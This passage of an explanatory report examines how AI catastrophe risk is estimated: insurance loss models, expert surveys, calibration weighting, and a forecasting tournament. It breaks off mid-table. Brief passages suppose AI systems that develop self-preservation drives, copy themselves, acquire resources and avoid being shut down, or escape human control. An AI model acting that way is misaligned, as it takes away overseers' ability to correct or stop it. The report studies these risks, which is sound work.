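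The simplest version of their model comes from insurance. If disasters strike at random at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes an average loss of E[Z], then

expected loss over t years = λ × t × E[Z].

A disaster that happens once in 200 years and costs $100 billion has an expected cost of $500 million a year. If either the rate or the loss is off by a factor of ten, the expected cost is too.

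US insurers already do part of this for terrorism. Standard commercial policies covered terrorism before the September 2001 attacks, according to Hemenway (2026), in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*. Afterwards the federal government created a program to share the largest losses. In 2024 the government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spread radioactive cesium about 10 kilometers downwind. The estimates had to cover damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical costs.

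Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, an AI Frontiers article, argues that the government should estimate the possible losses from the most severe AI risks, as policymakers did for terrorism. Terrorism, like AI, had too little relevant history for insurers to price it in the usual way.

The comparison works best for the size of a loss. An insurer knows which buildings it covers near the Atlanta street corner and how many people work in them. The questions about the bomb did not cover its likelihood, and the program's history is little help in estimating it. The program has never had to pay out, according to *TRIA has never paid a claim* (Recamara, 2026). Even if this meant there had been no qualifying attacks in 20 years, the 95% upper bound on their rate would be about one every seven years, which is far too high to be useful.

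Scenarios can still reveal gaps in insurance coverage that exist regardless of how likely the event is. The US Treasury modeled a combined physical and digital attack on data centers in Virginia and estimated insured losses of $14.6 billion. Recamara reports that 88% of this fell under a type of coverage that the program was not designed to handle. A similar exercise for AI could show who would bear the cost of a large failure, even if its probability were unknown.

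Underwriters also lose money when they set prices too low, which gives them a reason to be accurate. That incentive weakens for the largest disasters, since an insurer cannot lose more than it owns, and disappears for human extinction because nobody would be left to make a claim.

### Partial data and no data

In September 2026 Jackson, Raman and colleagues published *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, based on a workshop with 22 experts. The European Union's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced AI models for "state of the art" risk modeling, but the paper reports no consensus on what that is. The experts' open questions include how to structure a risk model, how much of the range of risks it should cover, how finely to divide the steps, and how to combine test results with expert opinion. They also include how to measure a risk model's quality, how to keep track of its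 assumptions, and who should build, check and update it.

Jackson and colleagues explain why methods from other fields do not transfer easily. Reactor analysts can specify most of the ways a plant might fail, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can make errors that don't show in its output. Standard cybersecurity methods assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly. Networks that represent how one event affects another can handle steps that depend on each other, but they need many probabilities that experts find hard to supply. Research on catastrophic AI risk has produced increasingly detailed scenarios but few ways of assigning probabilities to them.

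These difficulties are much worse for some harms than for others. Murray and colleagues believe their method could extend to loss of control, though they note that the stage estimating risk without AI would have to work differently. The table compares what a modeler could use for each input.

| Input | Ransomware attacks | Loss of control of a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without AI | Records from earlier years | Does not exist |
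| Number of attempts | Known groups and reported attacks | No cases |
| Chance that each step succeeds | Incident reports and tests of current AI | Tests of much weaker systems |
| Damage | Ransoms and repair costs | No cases |

Better benchmarks would not fill the right-hand column. Murray and colleagues use only tests on which the best AI systems still score well below the maximum, because a test that every system passes cannot distinguish between them. A superintelligence would probably get full marks on any test based on what human experts can do, so its risk would lie beyond the end of the curve. Specialists could use their judgment to extend the curve, but the test score would no longer constrain their estimates.

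If the ransomware estimates proved accurate for several years, that would be good evidence that the specialists understand ransomware. It would not test their judgment on whether a superintelligence would seek power or whether anyone could stop it, which requires different knowledge.

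## Surveys that ask AI experts for a probability

In models that multiply the probabilities of each step toward a catastrophe, most of those probabilities come from experts. It is quicker to ask experts for the overall probability. AI Impacts, a research organization, has done this several times since 2016, and its surveys are the usual source for the claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction.

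### Different questions, different catastrophes

In October 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues to take a survey, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. AI Impacts asked all respondents to suppose that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

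Each respondent also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would ever cause it, and a second estimated the probability that they would do so within 100 years. The median was 5% in both groups. A third group estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it, with a median of 10%.

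The two groups differed less than their medians suggest. The median was 10% for extinction from losing control of AI and 5% for extinction from AI advances in general, although the first is only one way the second could happen and so cannot be more likely. But 51% of the group asked about control gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of the other group. People favor round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of a group answers 10% or higher. With groups of this size, the difference between 47% and 51% could be due to chance.

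Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of AI progress. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why they are 69 years apart.

People who work on AI safety give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a meeting on existential risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so a nuclear war could count. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put extinction below 10% but thought that permanent disempowerment had a significant chance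 of happening and might not make the future bad. Most people at such a meeting have already decided that these risks are worth devoting their careers to, so their median is not an estimate of what AI experts in general believe.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds of questions about 24 categories of AI risk, rating the severity only of those they knew about. They estimated the chance that each would cause "catastrophic" harm within five years if governments and organizations took no new measures to prevent it. The average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 categories. For AI systems with goals that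 conflict with human ones, it was about 17%, or 9% if governments and organizations made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks.

The bar for a catastrophe was far lower here than in the AI Impacts survey, so these figures are less alarming than they seem next to its 5%. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses would count. By the comparison Carlsmith used, $100 billion is less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year.

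The 24 figures also cannot simply be combined. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

If the same events would trigger all of the catastrophic outcomes, the chance of at least one could be little higher than the chance of the most likely one, which was 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

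| Survey | People answering | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,704 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, if machines can do every task better than people | Median 5% |
| Same | 1,321 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| Same | 661 | Inability to control AI causes it | Median 10% |
| Same | 655 | AI advances cause it within 100 years | Median 5% |
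| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 34 to 163 per risk | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm within five years, for each risk | Highest mean 21.5% |

Estimates can also differ because they assume different things about how people will develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model of competition between AI developers. The model starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race at full speed. Someone who thinks such a race unlikely could accept that figure and still put the overall risk at 10%. In the model, coordination between developers lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points when the starting figure is 75%, but by only 21 points when it is 25%.

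### The dispute over framing

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions in 2023 and declined to answer them. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that required respondents to assume machines would someday outperform people at everything, which not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey but later regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how AI would cause it.

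The three questions directly about extinction or disempowerment omitted the assumption Dietterich criticized, and their medians were at least as high, so the assumption probably did not produce the 5%. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. Two people who both say 5% may be imagining different events, and AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear what kinds of extremely bad outcome respondents had in mind.

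Critics also suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Only about 8% of the people AI Impacts contacted said the worst outcome had at least a 5% chance. The true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 8% to 94%, depending on what those who did not reply would have said. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that the bias was large. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group.

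That last result is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the 5% figure. It also shows that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same typical answer as everyone else, which supports Dietterich's complaint that most respondents were not doing a careful risk analysis. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though researchers' expected dates for advanced AI moved much earlier between the last two surveys. Researchers may have a stable view of the danger, or they may find 5% a convenient way to say "unlikely, but worth taking seriously".

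Some people who say 5% might mean something far smaller. This suspicion grew after an experiment in which people gave far lower answers when asked for odds instead of percentages. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million risk and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them meant tiny probabilities. Misunderstanding is therefore a less likely explanation of the median, but the survey did not require respondents to justify their figures.

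### A main worry is not a probability

Researchers at University College London (UCL) thought asking for probabilities was the wrong approach. In June and July 2024 they surveyed people who had written AI papers and included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 topics. Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk. The most common worry, deliberate misuse by criminals and others, accounted for 10.6%.

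O'Donovan and colleagues present the result as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives, and they criticize AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. AI Impacts has replied that the UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for its own. UCL reports 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, while the 4% counts only the responses UCL analyzed.

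The results of the two surveys are compatible. Suppose 100 homeowners each think there is a 5% chance that their house will burn down during their lifetime. If asked for their main worry about the house, most might say the mortgage, and perhaps three would say fire. That would not mean that the chance of a fire is 3%, or that the other 97 think it is zero. People's main worry depends on how probable something is, but also on how soon it might happen, how bad it would be and how often they are reminded of it. Each person can also name only one worry, so a risk that everyone ranks second would not appear in the results.

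Answers in the AI Impacts survey fit this explanation. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario listed. The 5% medians for extinction or similar outcomes come from the same survey.

The UCL figure of 3% also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They put worries about aligning and controlling AI in a separate category (4.0%) and worries about superintelligent or sentient systems in another (2.0%). A fear that an AI would escape control might fit any of the three. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason, and adds that the value of the answers did not lie in "their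 predictive power".

A researcher's probability estimate can't be inferred from their opinion about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A person could take that position with a 1% estimate of extinction, because the loss would be so great, or with no fear of extinction, because of what AI might do to jobs. Another person could put the risk at 20% but oppose a slowdown because they expect less careful developers to take the lead.

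### Why the experts disagree

Individual estimates vary far more than the medians do. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. To find out why estimates differ so much, Field asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed with nine statements about AI and how well they knew certain technical ideas.

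The answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that people might not be able to control, and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.9 for the claim that people can always turn AI off, while safety researchers averaged 1.3.

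The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all the experts surveyed, 63% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the argument that staying switched on and gaining resources would be useful to systems with very different goals. Field suggests that any discussion of the risk should start with better explanations of such ideas.

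Learning the arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to learn them. Field's survey cannot separate these explanations, and it included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program where Field worked. The pattern was weaker in the much larger AI Impacts survey, where respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents.

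Field's clusters suggest that much of the disagreement is model uncertainty. Experts who disagree about whether a superintelligence would have goals of its own are describing two different kinds of machine, so the average of their probabilities does not estimate the risk from either one.

### Testing the experts first

In other fields, analysts have tested experts as well as asking for their opinions, which makes the experts' judgment partly checkable. The best-known method is the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke at Delft University of Technology. Analysts have used it to assess the dangers of nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions, among many other subjects.

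Along with the questions of interest, each expert answers perhaps ten or twenty test questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to these, or will know them soon, but the expert does not. For each test question, the expert gives three numbers: a low value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below it; a middle value, with an equal chance that the truth is above or below it; and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is above it. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

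Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should therefore have about 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the four bands. Let pᵢ be the expected share in each band, sᵢ the actual share and N the number of questions. The analyst calculates

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance, using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

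An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards precision. If rᵢ is the share of the whole scale that each band covers, the informativeness of an answer is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ),

averaged over the questions. An expert's weight is calibration multiplied by informativeness. In this invented example, the possible answers run from 0 to 100 and each expert's answers are equally informative throughout.

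| Expert | Typical low, middle and high values | True values in the four bands | Calibration | Informativeness | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 50, 60 | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 83.3% |
| B | 48, 50, 52 | 4, 6, 5, 5 | 0.0009 | 2.58 | 0.2% |
| C | 20, 50, 80 | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 16.5% |

Expert B sounds the most knowledgeable, but the true answer fell outside B's range on nine of 20 questions, when about two would be expected. An ordinary average would give B a third of the weight. Analysts usually drop any expert whose calibration falls below a minimum. With that cutoff, the weight acts as a strictly proper scoring rule in the long run.

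In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested whether the weights improve predictions, using 33 studies that had applied the model. They set the weights with 80% of each study's test questions and used the remaining questions to compare the weighted combination with a simple average of the experts. The weighted combination did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in 1,000 if the two methods were equally good. It did better because it was more precise: it was about twice as informative, though somewhat less well calibrated. An earlier analysis by Robert Clemen, which held back one question at a time in 14 studies, had found no significant advantage from weighting.

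There is reasonably good evidence that performance on some test questions predicts performance on others. There is less evidence that it predicts performance on the questions analysts want answered, because usually nobody finds out the answers to those. Analysts therefore try to choose test questions that are as similar as possible to the real ones.

### Test questions for superintelligence

The analyst must know the answer to a test question, so no test question could be about a superintelligence. The closest substitutes are questions about existing AI. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment-processing website, and it will be possible to check many of these forecasts within a few years. But each respondent saw only four of the tasks, which is too few to grade an individual. Someone could also do well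 on most of the tasks just by guessing the general pace of AI progress.

It would be better to ask experts to predict the results of unpublished safety experiments. Before a company released its results, an analyst could ask how often a new model had tried to avoid being switched off, or how much a certain kind of training had reduced deception. Experts who see AI as a tool should expect different results from those who see it as an agent, so the results would provide evidence about these views. The analyst would have to describe each experiment in detail, including the wording of the prompts.

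Even a perfect record on such questions would leave two problems. An expert who understands current models may be wrong about much more capable ones, and no available test could reveal this. The method also checks only the middle of an expert's range. Suppose two experts each give certain outcomes a one-in-1,000 chance, but these happen one time in 1,000 for the first expert and one time in 100 for the second. Over 20 questions, the first has a 98% chance of seeing no such outcome and the second an 82% chance, so the test would seldom distinguish them, although their estimates of extinction could differ by a factor of ten.

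### When not to ask

Granger Morgan, an engineer and policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who conducted many such studies, argued in 2014 that analysts sometimes should not ask experts for probabilities at all, and should not do so as a cheap substitute for research. He considered it worthwhile only if the best available studies would still leave a gap in knowledge when officials have to decide. There must also be experts whose knowledge lets them make predictions about the subject, because people can know a great deal about something without being able to forecast it. When both conditions hold, Morgan recommended careful preparation and long interviews in which experts explain their reasoning, whereas the AI Impacts survey took about 15 minutes.

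The risk from superintelligence arguably meets the condition about research, since governments may have to act before anyone can settle the question. Dietterich would still prefer to fund careful studies of each risk. It is more doubtful that anyone has the necessary expertise. AI researchers know how to build and test current systems, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that these researchers are not experts in forecasting AI. Saeri and colleagues say much the same about their panel of risk specialists. Nobody has shown that either kind of knowledge helps people predict what a superintelligence would do.

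AI Impacts gives two reasons for asking anyway. First, people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys showed that this was false. A survey is the right way to check a claim about what researchers believe. Second, AI Impacts argues that policymakers have to guess about the future in any case, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. This is plausible, but for superintelligence there is no record that could confirm it.

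Morgan also advised against averaging the answers of experts who have different views of how the world works. Suppose half of a panel sees AI as a tool and puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, while the other half sees it as an agent and puts the risk at 30%. The average is about 15%, which no one on the panel believes. Reporting the two groups separately would let a government see which of its decisions depend on who is right.

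## The forecasting tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to the end of October 2022. The tournament required much more of its 169 participants than the AI Impacts surveys did. Eighty were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or existential risk in general, and the other 89 were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in scored tournaments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organizers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead to agreement.

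Participants began by making forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they then discussed their forecasts online within their own group, either experts or superforecasters, and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. In later stages the two groups worked together in mixed teams, and each team summarized the arguments behind its members' forecasts. The institute offered prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

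### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

The institute could eventually grade forecasts against what happened for questions with answers due by 2030. Participants couldn't wait until 2100 for a prize, so it used reciprocal scoring for later dates. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast. They scored higher the closer those predictions were to the actual forecasts.

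The method relies on participants expecting each other to study the evidence and report what it supports, because then the best way to predict the others' answers is to study the evidence too. But participants are rewarded for predicting each other's opinions. Someone who has a sound private reason to believe the risk is 20%, but expects the others to say 1%, will get the best score by predicting 1%.

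People with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risk. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. The top fifth of AI experts, which contained only five people, put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. This would favor the lower estimates if reciprocal scores indicated good long-range judgment. But superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may simply know one another's opinions better.

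### A gap that debate did not close

The tournament defined extinction as a drop in the world's population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. The table gives the median estimates for 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
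| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The figures for AI come from about 30 AI experts, and the others from experts in all fields. In percentage points, the two sides differed most over AI and least over nuclear war.

Months of discussion and prizes for persuasion hardly changed these positions. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, reports that participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start on the questions that had divided them most, such as extinction from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence like ideal Bayesians. They think participants may instead have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody could embarrass them over a forecast for 2100. As support, they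 found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The same people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

There are more ordinary explanations too. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the details were forgotten. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters.

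People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement about AI probably reflects broader differences in how fragile people think the world is.

Waiting a few years for the outcome would do almost nothing to settle the disagreement. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, and the experts' was 0.02%. If AI has not caused extinction by the end of 2030, that will favor the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of about 1.0002.

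### What 38 questions revealed

The tournament also included questions that people could check much sooner. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters more so. The table shows the average probability each group had given to what happened.

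| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But all four resulted from the same rapid improvement in language models, so the evidence is much weaker. If they count as a single surprise, they favor the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

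Earlier evidence points the same way. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated the scores at first. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

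The experts lost their advantage on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

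Individual experts and superforecasters did no better than two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to assume that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never occurred. This limits what the comparison can show about catastrophes, because a forecaster who always predicts no change will have a perfect record on extinction until it happens.

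### Short-range accuracy and long-range estimates

The organizers had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would help show whose long-range estimates deserved more trust. They compared participants' short-range scores with their estimates of each risk by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The best short-range forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

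This result does not support choosing the 0.38% estimate on the grounds that superforecasters have good records, or the 3% estimate on the grounds that experts foresaw AI progress more clearly. One estimate may still be better than the other, but comparing the two groups' forecasting records has not yet shown which.

A real relationship could also have escaped notice, since anyone's accuracy on 38 questions is partly luck. Let r be the correlation that would appear if people's accuracy could be measured perfectly, and ρ the correlation between their scores on two separate sets of 38 questions. Leaving aside any error in the risk estimates, the correlation in the data should be about

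r × √ρ.

Suppose that r is 0.3 and ρ is 0.25. These invented values would give an observed correlation of 0.15, about the smallest that would be statistically significant among 169 people. If the true relationship were any weaker, a study of this size would probably miss it. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI, so they may have measured the wrong skill.

Even a strong correlation would have needed careful interpretation. If the most accurate forecasters had all put the risk of AI killing everyone near zero, that alone would not have shown they were right. We would also have to assume that skill at predicting the price of hydrogen two years ahead extends to an unprecedented event almost 80 years ahead.

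The errors about AI progress are more relevant than the overall scores, but they mainly concern when advanced AI will arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that cheap AI systems able to replace all human labor would exist by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was then 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. Among the AI experts, it was 6%, compared with 2%. The comparison is inexact because the later question covered extinction from any cause. Still, superforecasters who had been wrong only about the pace of AI would apparently have moved to about 1%, and the experts' figure would still have been six times as high. Most of the disagreement was about what advanced AI would do, which AI scores on a mathematics test cannot settle.

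### Looking for events that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to discuss the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the institute defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. It chose them because they disagreed. Eleven were skeptics, made up of nine superforecasters and two experts. The other 11, who were concerned about the risk, were all experts referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement.

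Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of that movement had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain their disagreement this time. The institute therefore asked the participants to look for cruxes, which are events observable by 2030 that would change their estimates.

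As in the argument-failure formula, a person's present estimate has to be the weighted average of the estimates they would hold after learning whether an event happened. In one of the institute's illustrations, a concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some good news. The estimate would fall to 6.2% with the good news and rise to 29.7% without it, and the weighted average of the two is 25%. So if both sides consider an event equally likely, they should not expect the news to narrow the gap between them on average. An event can do that only if they disagree about its probability. Morris writes that many of the tournament's short-range questions failed because people with very different fears about 2100 expected the same things to happen by 2030.

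One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger, the institute's research director, explains in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the skeptics put the chance of this at around 1%. If it happened, their estimate of an existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to about 1%. If it did not, the same averaging implies that their estimate would fall only to about 0.09%.

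Averaged over both possible outcomes, the result was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The institute had hoped to find stronger cruxes, and it acknowledges that others might still find them. The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants wanted to know how research on controlling AI would turn out, while the skeptics wanted to see whether AI would help to create lethal technologies or try to gain power. Both groups expected to learn little from the economic effects of AI over the next few years, but a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds.

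The groups were much closer on questions about the very long run. The skeptics thought there was a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge loss of population or widespread misery within the next 1,000 years, and the concerned group said 40%. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450.

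This difference probably comes from the reference classes the two groups used. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the extinctions of animals that followed the arrival of humans. Events before 2030 are unlikely to show which reference class is better.

### Percentages and odds

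There is also reason to doubt that a figure such as 0.12% matches what a person believes. The tournament's researchers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, they asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage, and supplied ten examples for comparison, such as the chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a newborn will become US president (1 in 10 million).

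The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The AI median was about 600,000 times lower than before. By comparison, the concerned participants and skeptics in the 2023 project differed by a factor of less than 200.

It is unclear which answer is closer to what people believed. People asked for a percentage tend to give whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. The examples may have pushed answers toward lower probabilities, because anyone who thinks extinction is less likely than a particular baby becoming president has to give a probability below 1 in 10 million. The researchers introduced the examples and the new format together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Perhaps most people had no settled probability to report in either format.

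An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement, thought the tournament's participants would be less vulnerable to this effect than the public, because most of the experts had already formed views about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate by a factor of 600. Karger acknowledges that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

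Part of the difficulty is that probabilities cannot go below zero. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* explains that someone whose true estimate is close to zero therefore has much more room to err upward than downward. If 99 people say one in a million and one person says 1% by mistake, the average is about one in 10,000, a hundred times too high. The tournament used medians, which a few such mistakes barely affect, but a bias that most people share would still distort them.

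Some people make the opposite error and treat a small chance as none. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's individual answers, finds that six superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero. They may only have been rounding. Someone who really assigned a probability of zero could never raise it using Bayes' rule, whatever evidence appeared.

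Nassim Taleb, a writer on rare events, and several colleagues have called research on superforecasting a "masquerade", partly because they doubt it can assess extreme risks. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) replies by asking how anyone could justify extreme precautions without at least a tacit judgment of how likely the disaster is. The reply is fair, since a government cannot guard against everything, but it does not show that anyone can estimate these probabilities well.

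Researchers could test whether forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. Morris proposes using simulated worlds in which the true probabilities are known. Success would show that some people can distinguish very small probabilities in a well-defined world, but not that they understand what a superintelligence would do.

### Newer estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of superforecasters, AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and other specialists. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that would kill more than 10% of the world's population, as its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes. In September it put a similar question to four leading AI models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the results.

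| Who estimated the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
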